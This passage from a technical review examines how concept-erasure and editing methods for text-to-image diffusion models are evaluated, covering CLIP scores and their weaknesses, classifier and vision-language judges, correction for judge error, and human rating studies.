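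The CLIP scores for everyday captions are even less comparable across the two papers. Orgad and colleagues reported 31.24 for the unedited model and 30.88 after TIME's edits. Arad and colleagues, using CLIP ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels, reported 26.50 and 26.12. The FID values in the two papers are identical, which suggests that the images were the same. TIME's edits lowered the score by almost the same amount in both papers, 0.36 and 0.38, but the change in scoring lowered it by about 4.7 points, roughly thirteen times as much. Comparing the first paper's unedited score with the second's edited score would therefore make TIME appear to have done serious harm.

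### What CLIP has trouble seeing

CLIP learned by matching each image with its caption among many others. For most photographs, it can do this by recognizing which things are present, because few other captions mention the same ones. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that this kind of task requires little else. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard collections and asked several models to find the matching images. Most models did only slightly worse than with intact captions.

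The ARO benchmark has more than 50,000 cases in which the right and wrong captions contain the same words. In the part that tests attributes, the model might see a picture of a crouched cat and an open door and have to reject a caption that swaps the two adjectives. CLIP was right 62% of the time on this part, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 56% on spatial relations, such as whether the dog is behind the tree or the tree is behind the dog, and 61% on verbs, such as whether the horse is eating the grass or the grass is eating the horse.

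*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier, harder test of the same ability. Experts wrote 400 examples, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model earns the text score on an example only if it picks the right caption for each picture. The image score requires the right picture for each caption, and the group score requires both. Random scoring would succeed on 25% of examples for the text and image scores and about 17% for the group score. None of the models tested, including CLIP, did much better than chance.

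Grammar is only part of the difficulty. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) sorts the examples by what they require and reports that CLIP beat chance on all three scores only for examples that don't really test how words combine. On the 38 examples where the decisive detail is hard to see, CLIP's image and group scores were zero. For the same reason, CLIP could miss an edit that alters a small detail.

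These weaknesses do little harm when the prompt has one object. To distinguish "A puppy" from "A green puppy", CLIP mainly has to detect green. They matter much more in a scene with several objects. Suppose that, after the edit that turns roses blue, the model is prompted for roses in a white vase and generates red roses in a blue vase. CLIP compares the image with "roses in a white vase" and "blue roses in a white vase". Because the image contains roses, a vase and a lot of blue, CLIP may well match it to the second text. The edit would then count as a success, although the roses stayed red and the blue leaked onto the vase.

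Counting raises a similar problem. Winoground includes caption pairs that swap two numbers, such as three people and two windows versus two people and three windows. A judge that mostly detects which words apply to an image has little basis for telling them apart. The generator can also miscount. Basu and colleagues left counts out of their 2023 localization search because Stable Diffusion so often drew the wrong number of objects even before editing.

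CLIP also handles negation poorly, and newer models have not solved this problem. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP with multiple-choice questions about what is and is not in a picture. The best score was 39%, from the original CLIP on MS-COCO images, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. One cause is that few training captions contain a negation, at most 0.7% according to *Not Just What's There* (2026). As a result, CLIP gives "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" nearly the same embedding, and *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds the same problem in larger CLIP models. A test of concept erasure therefore cannot rely on CLIP to choose between "a picture with Snoopy" and "a picture without Snoopy". The second caption has to name something that should be there instead,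 such as an ordinary dog.

The editing papers report other failures. When Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to give a celebrity glasses, the whole face sometimes changed into a different person's. A forced choice between the celebrity with and without glasses could still count this as a success because the glasses are there. Orgad and colleagues had to drop the profession "mover" from their study of gender because CLIP could not classify the people in those images as male or female. They noticed that failure before testing, but errors are harder to notice when CLIP assigns high confidence to the wrong label.

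### When the judge shares an encoder with the model

Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts with a CLIP ViT-L text encoder, and SD-XL uses both CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-G. Evaluating their images with CLIP therefore means using a model related to part of the generator, sometimes closely. Arad and colleagues, for example, computed their scores for everyday captions with a ViT-L model. At the very least, the judge needs a separate, unedited copy of the encoder. ReFACT and Diff-QuickFix change weights in the text encoder, so sharing the edited copy would change the judge along with the generator.

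Separate copies can still make the same mistakes. If the encoder gives two prompts nearly the same embedding, the generator will tend to draw the same picture for both. A judge with the same weakness will then give that picture about the same score for either prompt, so the score will not reveal the error. *Know "No" Better* (2025) trained a version of CLIP to handle negation better and put its text encoder into image generators in place of the original. The generators then followed negated prompts better, which is evidence that the encoder contributes to generation failures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues hypothesize a similar link for relations between objects, because generators that use CLIP to read prompts have trouble drawing such relations, while Imagen, which uses the language model T5, does better. However, Imagen may differ from the other generators in more than its encoder.

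CLIP scores may also be biased towards methods that optimize for something close to what CLIP measures. To make Joe Biden president, ReFACT looks for a change that moves CLIP's representation of "The President of the United States" towards "Joe Biden" and away from "Donald Trump" and some unrelated captions. The forced-choice test then checks whether the image is closer to "Joe Biden" than to "Donald Trump". ReFACT optimizes nearly the same comparison, but on the prompt rather than the image and with a different CLIP model. TIME matches keys and values inside the UNet, which is further from what CLIP measures, so part of ReFACT's lead over TIME could come from this difference.

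Neither Orgad and colleagues nor Arad and colleagues measured the size of such a bias. Gu and colleagues used a stricter test, in which TIME overtook ReFACT in efficacy on TIMED. This result is consistent with the bias but cannot confirm it, because their threshold is also a CLIP score. A direct test would have people, or a model trained differently, judge the same saved images. If ReFACT's lead shrank, the shared encoder would be a likely cause.

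The problem is smaller for some newer generators because they don't share a text encoder with CLIP. PixArt-α encodes prompts with T5, and SANA uses a small language model. CLIP still has trouble with word order and negation.

### Better choices, encoders and measures

A forced choice gives a result for every image without requiring a decision about what counts as a low score. Zarei and colleagues used one to test erasure in PixArt-α. Their "identity accuracy" is the share of images that are closer to a neutral text, such as "a painting", than to the erased one, such as "Van Gogh style". This suits the task better than measuring a drop in the Van Gogh score, but it can count a ruined image as a successful erasure, since a smear of paint may be closer to "a painting" than to "Van Gogh style". Also requiring a minimum score with the neutral text, similar to the threshold used by Gu and colleagues,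 would exclude at least some of these cases.

Stronger encoders of the same kind have not reliably fixed CLIP's blind spots. In the 2025 negation test, two newer models, SigLIP and AIMV2, did no better than the original CLIP. Increasing model size did not fix the trouble with word order either. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) compared a medium and a large version of a retrained CLIP on ARO. The large version did better on attributes (57.8% against 53.2%) but worse on relations and on both tests of word order.

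Special training has a larger effect. Yuksekgonul and colleagues created NegCLIP by training CLIP further on captions with rearranged words and on very similar images. In the two order tests below, the model has to pick the original caption from five versions, so guessing gives 20%, compared with 50% in the other two tests.

| Model | Attributes | Relations | Order, Flickr30k | Order, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
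| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.2 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 47.3 |
| NegCLIP ViT-B/32 | 71.0 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 86.0 |
| CapPa ViT-L/14, trained to write captions | 89.3 | 86.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Caption writer that receives no image | 83.7 | 86.2 | 98.8 | 98.7 |

The model in the last row receives no image, yet it gets almost every order question right because scrambled captions are ungrammatical or describe implausible events, such as grass eating a horse. High scores on ARO therefore need not come from using the image. CapPa, which does use the image, scores only 5.6 points higher than this model on attributes and slightly lower on relations. Some of NegCLIP's gain may likewise come from learning which captions sound plausible.

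A bias towards plausible text would be a problem in a judge of edits. Many edits aim for something implausible, such as a green dog, and the judge would choose "A dog" too often. Despite its gains elsewhere, NegCLIP also did no better than the original CLIP on negation. *Not Just What's There* warns that further training can overwrite what CLIP has already learned, and *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* reports that some models trained on artificial negated captions began to match texts with unrelated images. Anyone who uses such a model as a judge should first check it on ordinary pictures whose content is known.

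For artists' styles, Zarei and colleagues found CLIP less reliable and added a measure called CSD, short for Contrastive Style Descriptors. CSD compares the style of one image with that of others, so nobody has to put brushwork into words. They reported both measures in one experiment on PixArt-α, in which they withheld the artist's name from six of the model's 28 blocks. They chose the six either by trying every run of adjacent blocks or by their own, much faster ranking:

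| Blocks that did not receive the style | CLIP score | CSD score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2255 | 0.8481 |
| Six, found by trying every run | 0.2023 | 0.7669 |
| Six, found by the ranking | 0.2061 | 0.7781 |

The ranking achieved 84% of the exhaustive search's drop when measured with CLIP and 86% with CSD, so the choice of measure made no difference to the conclusion. CSD was more useful for single artists, because Zarei and colleagues could set a threshold on its score and count how many styles were still recognizable. They found that withholding the artist's name from four blocks removed about 80% of the styles.

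This agreement on averages does not show which measure is right about a particular picture. A drop in CSD is also ambiguous in the same way as a drop in CLIP score, because a ruined image no longer resembles Van Gogh's style either. Zarei and colleagues used CSD to choose the 30 artists for their erasure experiments, but they still measured the erasure with CLIP.

They also asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, whether the concept appears in the picture. If an edit ruins the image, LLaVA can correctly answer no to separate questions about the old and new concepts, whereas a forced choice would have to pick one. But Zarei and colleagues considered LLaVA, too, less reliable for artists' styles.

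## Classifiers and question-answering models as judges

A classifier assigns an image one or more labels from a fixed list, and a detector also marks where each labelled thing is. To measure erasure with either, an evaluator prompts the edited model for the target concept and counts the images in which the judge does not find it. To measure retention, the evaluator prompts for other concepts and counts the images in which the judge finds the one requested. Let $h(x,c)$ be 1 if the judge finds concept $c$ in image $x$ and 0 if it does not. For $N$ images,

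$$\text{Erasure} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-h(x_i,\text{target})\big), \qquad \text{Retention} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i,c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the non-target concept named in the prompt for image $i$.

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasure methods this way on 206 concepts, with 30 images per prompt and a different judge for each kind of concept. The table shows percentage retention for randomly chosen concepts of the same kind as the target. Concept Ablation fine-tunes the model to treat the target as a broader concept, such as "cat" as "animal". UCE edits the cross-attention weights in closed form, and MACE combines such an edit with LoRA training.

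| Concepts | Judge | Unedited model | Concept Ablation | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | ML-Decoder, trained on MS-COCO objects | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.4 | 91.6 |
| Celebrities | GIPHY Celebrity Detector, 2,300 faces | 78.7 | 89.6 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Artists' styles | Style classifier with 129 classes | 67.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 62.4 |
| Logos | YOLOv11, fine-tuned on 30 logos | 43.5 | 48.1 | 38.3 | 36.9 |

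For sexual, violent and other harmful content, they used ML-Decoder together with two specialized classifiers, NudeNet and Q16.

### The limit set by the unedited model

Even the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored only 43.5% for logos. A logo counts as retained only if the model draws it and the judge recognizes it, so, ignoring false alarms, the score is the product of the two rates. A score of 43.5% could mean that the model draws the right logo half the time and the judge recognizes 87% of those, or that the model draws it 87% of the time and the judge recognizes half. Someone has to look at the images to tell which is closer to the truth.

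UCE retained similar percentages of styles (39.7%) and logos (38.3%), but relative to the unedited model it kept 59% of the styles and 88% of the logos, so it damaged styles much more. Erasure rates also need to be compared with the unedited model, because they can overstate an edit's success. When prompts named a logo, the judge failed to find it in 57.3% of the unedited model's images, which would have counted as successful erasures after an edit.

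The limit also depends on the prompts. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB), used the same celebrity detector on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. A language model wrote their prompts, about 10,000 per concept, which described scenes such as a singer perched on a velvet couch in a recording studio. The detector recognized the celebrity in 62.8% of the unedited model's images, compared with 89.7% in *EMMA*, where the prompt was just "a photo of" and the name. *EMMA*'s figure is also higher because Wei and colleagues excluded celebrities that the unedited model could not draw reliably.

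Screening the prompts also raises the limit. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) accepts a prompt only if a judge detects the concept in all five images that the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates from it. If the judge later fails to detect the concept, that failure is easier to attribute to the edit. But a prompt that produces a detectable concept 70% of the time still passes with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17%, so the limit remains somewhat below 100%. Like the filter for TIMED, the screen also removes harder cases, such as prompts that produce a faint or partly hidden concept.

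### When retention rises after an edit

Celebrity retention rose from 78.7% to 89.6% under Concept Ablation, and UCE and MACE produced similar gains. These gains are surprising because removing one celebrity should not make a model better at drawing others.

The unedited model's retention score may be too low. When prompts named the target celebrity, the judge recognized that person in 89.7% of the unedited model's images. The retention prompts have the same wording and name people from the same domain, so the retention score should be close to that figure. The two scores are within one percentage point of each other for objects, styles and logos, but 11 points apart for celebrities. If the unedited retention score had been 89.7%, Concept Ablation would show no gain and MACE a gain of 0.2 points. Stable Diffusion 2.1 shows a similar gap, 90.5% against 81.7%, so the people chosen for the retention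 test may have been harder to draw than average. That would explain the edited models' higher retention scores only if those models were tested on different people.

Generation settings could also have contributed. According to the supplement to *EMMA*, Concept Ablation ran with more denoising steps than the unedited model, and UCE used its own sampling code. Extra steps might give cleaner pictures, and Concept Ablation was also the only one of the three methods to raise retention for logos. But MACE, which gained the most on celebrities, used the standard code and the usual amount of computation per image. The edits may also have changed how the pictures were composed, for instance by producing more close-up portraits, in which faces would be easier for a detector to find.

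A fair comparison would regenerate the unedited images with each method's own code and number of steps, using the same names and seeds. Without it, the same unknown difference could also hide losses, since a method that damaged images of other celebrities might appear not to have.

### Fixed lists, real pictures and partial concepts

Many classifiers were trained on real photographs or paintings and may do worse on generated images. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a style classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks. It correctly classified 85.4% of paintings it had not seen, but only 41.2% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on the same collection, and 56.7% for version 2.0. Here too, the lower accuracy could be due to either the generator or the classifier.

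To solve this, they built a test in which both do well. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial photo editor to render every photograph in 60 styles. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results and trained one classifier for style and another for objects. The style classifier was right on 98.8% of the fine-tuned model's images, so a bad score is unlikely to be due to classifier error. However, the test is less realistic, because its "Van Gogh" is one consistent filter, much more uniform than the painter's work, and people don't ordinarily use the model under test.

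Because every image has both a style and an object label, Zhang and colleagues could measure retention within the target's domain and across domains. After removing a style, they checked the other styles and the objects. ESD, a method that fine-tunes the model to steer away from a concept, and UCE removed styles about equally well, with erasure rates of 98.58% and 98.40%. But ESD retained 80.97% of the other styles and 93.96% of the objects, while UCE retained 60.22% and 47.71%.

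A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of labels can mislabel images that fit none of them. After ESD had removed an object, prompts for it often produced pictures with no recognizable object, only textures resembling waves or foliage. The classifier had no label for "nothing recognizable" and mostly chose "Sea" or "Trees". Such a picture counted as a successful erasure when the removed object was a dog but as a failure when it was the sea, and ESD's erasure rate for the sea was unusually low. Neither result is strong evidence about whether the model retains information about what a dog or the sea looks like.

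The scoring rule also affects which methods do well. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues removed combinations such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. An image counted as a success only if the classifiers found neither a dog nor the style. An ordinary photograph of a dog would therefore count as a failure, although the combination is gone, so the rule favours methods that destroy both the object and the style. ESD had the highest erasure rate, 91.42%, but the classifiers recognized only 4.88% of its images of other objects in the same style and 14.72% of its images of the same object in other styles.

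Overlapping labels cause a different error. If a classifier has separate labels for "cassette player" and "tape player", it may label a good picture of a cassette player "tape player", which then counts as an erasure. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) merges such labels, which notably raises the unedited model's accuracy. Some evaluators instead count an object as present if its label is among the classifier's top five predictions. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) reports this measure alongside one based on the top prediction alone, using a classifier trained on Imagenette. Imagenette has only ten classes, so if the classifier chose only among those, random guessing would put the right label in the top five half the time.

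Detectors can also become less reliable as the generators they judge change. *GenEval* (2023), a benchmark that uses a detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, matched human raters on 91% of the 860 images on which all five raters agreed, compared with 87% for CLIP score. *DynEval* (2026) reports that *GenEval*'s detector often misses plainly visible objects. *EPIC* (2026) describes a similar drift after GPT-5.5 accepted some images that the detector-based test had rejected, in several categories including counting and position. GPT-5.5 rechecked only rejected images, so this comparison could not find images that the test had wrongly accepted. In an erasure test, a detector that misses visible objects makes the erasure look more thorough than it is.

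A yes-or-no label also leaves out how much of a concept remains. An edit might remove Van Gogh's swirling brushwork but keep his colours, or give a cartoon character the right outfit but the wrong face. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) shows images that get similar classifier predictions after an edit, although people would see different amounts of the concept in them. It recommends also examining the model's internal representations, which may show whether the model still encodes the concept. However, the person whose style or face is at issue will care mainly about what is visible.

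### Asking a model what is in the picture

A vision-language model such as LLaVA answers questions about an image without a list of labels, so the same model can check for Batman, the Eiffel Tower or a panther. Zarei and colleagues gave the located blocks of FLUX a neutral prompt and asked LLaVA whether the original concept still appeared in the image. The share of "yes" answers fell much further for copyrighted characters, places and celebrities than for animals, and they concluded that knowledge of animals is spread over more blocks.

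The neutral prompts are another possible explanation. They replaced Batman with "a character", which will rarely produce Batman by chance, but they replaced a panther with "an animal", which could well produce a panther or something close enough for LLaVA to answer "yes". Giving every block the neutral prompt and asking LLaVA the same question would show how often it answers "yes" when no block receives the concept's name. Zarei and colleagues did not report comparing LLaVA's answers with people's, so its error rate for each category is also unknown.

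Larger models are now also used to detect whether a concept is present. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026), for example, uses Qwen2.5-VL-72B for this.

HUB uses specialized classifiers for celebrities and harmful content, and a vision-language model, InternVL2.5-8B, for artists' styles and cartoon characters. InternVL receives four images generated from the same prompt, three by the original model and one by the edited model. It first checks whether any of the three reference images clearly shows the concept, and answers "wrong" if none does. Otherwise it describes the features that identify the concept, compares the fourth image with them and answers "yes", "no" or "idk". Because "idk" is for doubt or partial resemblance, the erasure rate for partly removed concepts depends on whether the evaluator counts "idk" as present, absent or neither.

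The reference images help the judge with concepts it may not recognize by name, but they can also lead to errors. One example printed in HUB tests for the style of Édouard Manet, using a prompt about Manet sitting at an outdoor café. InternVL's reasoning lists beards and hats as evidence, along with brush strokes and colours. An edited model could remove the style completely and still draw a bearded man in a hat. In another example, InternVL's reasoning included the claim that a green hat matched Mario's red one, although its final answer, that the picture did not show Mario, was correct.

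Moon and colleagues tested InternVL and a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on labelled images:

| Concepts | Judge | Finds the concept when present | Finds it when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon characters | InternVL2.5-8B | 83.2% | 1.5% |
| Cartoon characters | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.1% | 0.5% |
| Styles | InternVL2.5-8B | 82.5% | 4.7% |
| Styles | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1% | 9.9% |

Accuracy varied widely between styles, which the averages don't show. InternVL recognized 92.2% of Expressionist images and 72.8% of ukiyo-e images (Japanese woodblock prints), while Qwen recognized 57.5% and 95.5%. With Qwen as the judge, an edit that did nothing would seem to have removed the style from more than 40% of Expressionist images.

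### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can estimate the true rate from the observed one. Let $\theta$ be the true share of images that contain the concept, $t$ the share of those in which the judge finds it, and $f$ the share of the other images in which the judge wrongly finds it. The observed share $p$ is then

$$p = t\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

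*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for language models that grade text. The formula works for any judge that answers yes or no.

In HUB, InternVL found the target style in 63.8% of the unedited model's images and 36.3% of UCE's. With $t = 0.825$ and $f = 0.047$ from the table, the corrected shares are

$$\frac{0.638-0.047}{0.825-0.047} = 0.76 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.363-0.047}{0.825-0.047} = 0.41.$$

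With the correction, the fall is about 35 percentage points instead of 27.5, so the raw rates understate UCE's effect if the error rates apply. The correction also divides any error in $p$ by $t-f$, which makes the error 1.3 times as large here and would make it more than twice as large for Qwen on Expressionism. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that also allows for uncertainty in $t$ and $f$, which evaluators estimate from a limited number of human labels.

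The same calculation for RECELER, another method in HUB, gives a corrected share of −1%, which is impossible. InternVL found the style in 3.8% of RECELER's images, less than the assumed false-alarm rate of 4.7%, so the actual false-alarm rate on those images must have been lower. One likely reason is that Moon and colleagues measured the error rates on artistic movements such as Impressionism, while the benchmark asks about individual artists such as Monet and Warhol.

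InternVL may also miss the style more often after an edit, because a style that survives an edit is often fainter. Suppose it recognizes the style in only 60% of the UCE images that still have it, instead of 82.5%. The corrected share of images with the style is then 57% instead of 41%, and UCE has removed about a quarter of the style rather than nearly half.

Wei and colleagues found evidence that judges do worse after an edit. They hand-labelled the objects in images from the unedited model and from models edited with MACE, UCE and ESD, and compared these labels with the output of three judges. ShareGPT4V is a captioning model, and they counted the objects that its captions mentioned. The score is the number of objects on both lists divided by the number on either:

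| Judge | Unedited model | Edited models, average |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder | 0.970 | 0.678 |
| ShareGPT4V | 1.000 | 0.368 |
| CLIP with a threshold | 0.965 | 0.507 |

These figures cannot serve as $t$ and $f$, because they cover every object in the picture. If a judge correctly finds a person, a handbag and a backpack but also reports a suitcase that isn't there, it scores 0.75 even though it was right about the backpack. The images also differ in more than the edit, since the unedited ones came from prompts that named the object, while the edited ones also came from indirect prompts. Still, drops this large make it unsafe to assume that a judge is as accurate on edited images as on unedited ones.

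Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is imperfect, but believe that it still captures relative differences between methods. That holds if the judge makes the same errors on every method's images, which is doubtful when one method leaves shapeless textures and another leaves a clean picture of something else. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied this problem using language models as judges of exam answers. On biology questions, one judge's $t-f$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates on one of them could produce a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model. For a localized edit, this means having people label a sample of images from the original model and another from each edited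 version.

This need remains even with a shared set of tools. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) puts twelve erasure methods and nine metrics into one software library, so methods no longer have to be compared across papers that used different judges. But the judge may still make different errors on different methods' images.

### Agreement with people and the wording of the question

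*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo et al., 2026), a benchmark on negation, provides the most detailed recent check of vision-language judges. It compared eight judges with the majority of three human labels on each of 600 generated images. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The judges answered either one question about the whole prompt or a separate question about each object and statement. In a third version, the questions also phrased negated statements as negations, such as "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?"

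| Judge | Whole prompt | Separate questions | Separate, with negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.2 | 69.7 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.4 | 69.5 | 52.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.3 | 69.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 | 52.8 | 44.3 |
| mPLUG | 7.9 | 16.0 | 10.1 |

With separate questions, the best judges agree with the majority about as well as people agree with one another. A single annotator scored 65.6 against the majority of the other two, although that is a slightly harder comparison than the one used for the judges. Question wording mattered more than model size. Going from 8 to 38 billion parameters raised InternVL3.5's score by half a point, while phrasing negations in negative form lowered it by 17 to 19 points.

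Elfatairy and colleagues also built a judge from an object detector and other specialized components. It scored 72.0 and used far less memory than the largest models. They set some of its thresholds on 140 of the same 600 images, so it might score somewhat lower on new images.

For an erasure test, these results suggest that asking "Does this picture show Snoopy?" and counting "no" as a success is better than asking whether Snoopy is absent. For an edit that turns roses blue, separate questions about the colours of the roses and the vase should be more reliable than asking whether the picture matches the whole prompt. The validation covered colours, materials, sizes and positions of everyday objects in images generated by unedited models. Artists' styles, celebrities' faces and the half-removed concepts that edits leave behind would each need separate validation.

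## Human judgments

People can resolve cases that an automatic judge gets wrong. *TILDE* (2026) describes classifiers that fail on images in which a person clearly recognizes the concept, and checking a vision-language judge requires human labels. But people's answers vary with the wording of the question, the other images on the screen and what they already know.

### What raters are asked

The simplest question for human raters is whether the target concept is gone. *SPEED* (2025) had 30 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, vote yes or no on whether Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob had disappeared. On average, 98.76% of the votes were yes for the erasure method RECE. The vote was a useful check on CLIP because *SPEED*'s edits had left moderate CLIP scores of 24.18 for Snoopy and 23.44 for Mickey. However, a yes vote does not show what replaced the character.

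Styles are harder to judge by name, so *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) had 30 participants pick the artist from five options. Its method, which steers the denoising away from a concept, reduced recognition of Van Gogh from 83.7% with the unedited model to 25.9%. Random guessing would give 20%. Recognition of other artists changed little, from 80.3% to 82.0%. Another method, DNG, reduced recognition of Van Gogh to 30.4%, but it also reduced recognition of the other artists to 72.4%. The two methods would have looked similar if participants had seen only images from the Van Gogh prompts.

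*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced ESD, gave 13 participants five real works by an artist and asked them to rate another image against these. Some of the rated images were controls, either genuine works by the artist or works by artists with a similar style. Images from the ESD-x variant averaged 1.12, compared with 2.00 and 2.22 for two alternatives. Raters were not fully certain even about the genuine works, and they rated the similar artists relatively high. Without these controls, a reader might take any remaining resemblance to an erased artist such as Van Gogh as a failure of the edit.

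In other studies, raters also judge the rest of the picture. In *ScaleErasure* (2026), ten raters compared edited images with the original model's and scored erasure, preservation of unrelated regions and naturalness from 1 to 5. ESD-x received a total of 612 out of 1,000 for erasure, an average of 3.06, which is near the midpoint of the scale. Raters judged unrelated regions only in the picture where the erasure took place, so their scores don't measure damage to images generated from other prompts.

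*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) looked directly for damage to concepts that the edit should have left alone. The researchers showed 11 people from their own institution 50 pairs of images of such concepts. One image in each pair came from the original Stable Diffusion and the other from an edited model, in random order. Raters chose which image had better quality, which had fewer distortions and which matched the text better, or answered "Neutral".

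For UCE, raters preferred the original model on all three questions, but by a smaller margin on how well the picture matched the text. Automatic scores showed a similar pattern. A score based on questions about the picture, from *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024), fell only from 77.6 to 74.3 for non-erased concepts. A score for freedom from visible flaws fell from 87.71 to 72.44 after "cat" was removed. This agreement is only in overall trends, so it doesn't show that the automatic scores would catch a particular bad image. A "neutral" rating is also ambiguous, because it can mean that both pictures were good or that both were bad.

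### The LocoGen rating study

Basu and colleagues used human ratings to check whether LocoGen had found layers that control a concept. For each of 11 prompts, they generated three pairs of images with each of four models, for a total of 132 pairs. In each pair, one image came from the normal model and the other from the model with the prompt swapped in the located layers. Five people rated every pair from 1 to 5. For a style, 1 meant the style was still there and 5 meant it was "maximally removed". For a fact, 5 meant the picture showed the other person.

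The headline result is a 92.58% verification rate, which counts every rating above 1. Basu and colleagues describe it as a share of pairs, but no whole number of pairs out of 132 gives that percentage, while 611 of the 660 individual ratings does. They also published the shares for higher cut-offs. The last column below combines their figures, weighted by the number of prompts of each kind:

| Rating | Style | Objects | Facts | All |
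|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 90.28% | 92.22% | 100.00% | 92.58% |
| 3 or higher | 63.61% | 81.11% | 95.83% | 74.24% |
| 4 or higher | 37.50% | 62.22% | 86.67% | 53.18% |
| 5 | 13.89% | 39.44% | 59.17% | 29.09% |
| Number of ratings | 360 | 180 | 120 | 660 |

With a cut-off of 2, the method seems to work nearly always for styles and objects, with little difference between them. With a cut-off of 4, it works for most facts but for little more than a third of the style ratings. The claim that the method succeeds on styles therefore depends on the cut-off, but the three kinds rank in the same order at every cut-off, with facts changing most readily.

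The gaps between models also depend on the rating cut-off. Stable Diffusion 1 leads SD-XL by about 13 percentage points when ratings of 3 or higher count (82.42% against 69.70%), but by about one point when only the top rating counts (32.73% against 31.52%).

A low cut-off can be reasonable for Basu and colleagues' purpose, because if a rater sees even a slight loss of Van Gogh's style, the chosen layers probably have some influence on it. But an artist who wants the style gone would care about ratings of 4 and 5. The scale may also explain part of the difference between styles and facts. A picture usually shows either one president or another, whereas a style can fade by degrees, so raters are more likely to give it a middle rating.

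The design probably favoured high ratings. Raters knew which image had been modified, and the question asked whether the style had decreased. There were no control pairs to show how often people report a decrease when none was intended. There were also few prompts. "A town in the style of Monet" is on the list twice, and the results for facts come from two prompts, one about the British monarch and one about the American president.

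Most importantly, raters were asked only about the target, not whether the house was still a house or whether the picture had become distorted. They also rated images from the prompt swap, which doesn't change the model's weights, and not from LocoEdit's permanent edits, so the ratings provide no evidence about the side effects of those edits.

### A CLIP threshold set by people

In their 2023 search for layers that carry a concept, Basu and colleagues used people in a different way, to set the CLIP threshold for restored images. For each kind of attribute, such as style or colour, they took ten prompts and had people mark, yes or no, whether the image made by restoring a given layer was faithful to the caption. They kept the layers that passed on all ten prompts, averaged each layer's CLIP score over the prompts and used the lowest average as the threshold. With $A$ for the set of layers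 that passed, $c_j$ for the captions and $x_{a,j}$ for the image made by restoring layer $a$, the threshold is

$$\tau = \min_{a \in A}\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s(x_{a,j},\,c_j).$$

They then applied it to a much larger set of captions, for instance 560 for style, without further ratings.

Requiring success on all ten prompts is strict. If restoring a layer brings the style back 90% of the time, independently for each prompt, the layer passes with a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Using the minimum makes the test more lenient, because a single passing layer with a low average lowers the threshold for every other layer.

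The formula does not use the scores of layers that people rejected. If the accepted layers have average scores between 0.24 and 0.30, for example, the threshold is 0.24, and a rejected layer with an average of 0.25 would count as carrying the concept in the larger search. Ratings on a second set of prompts would show how often this happens, but Basu and colleagues report none. They also do not report how many people gave the ratings or how often the raters agreed.

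### Missing detail and low agreement

Image generation papers often leave out details of their human evaluations. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers, 20 of which included a human evaluation. Eleven of the 20 gave the number of raters, four gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well the raters agreed. Without these details, readers could not repeat most of these studies or judge how much of the results was noise.

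Otani and colleagues then measured agreement themselves with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. With general questions and the usual five-point scale labels, α was 0.18 for how real a picture looked and 0.07 for how well it matched its caption. More specific questions and labels raised these values to 0.39 and 0.26.

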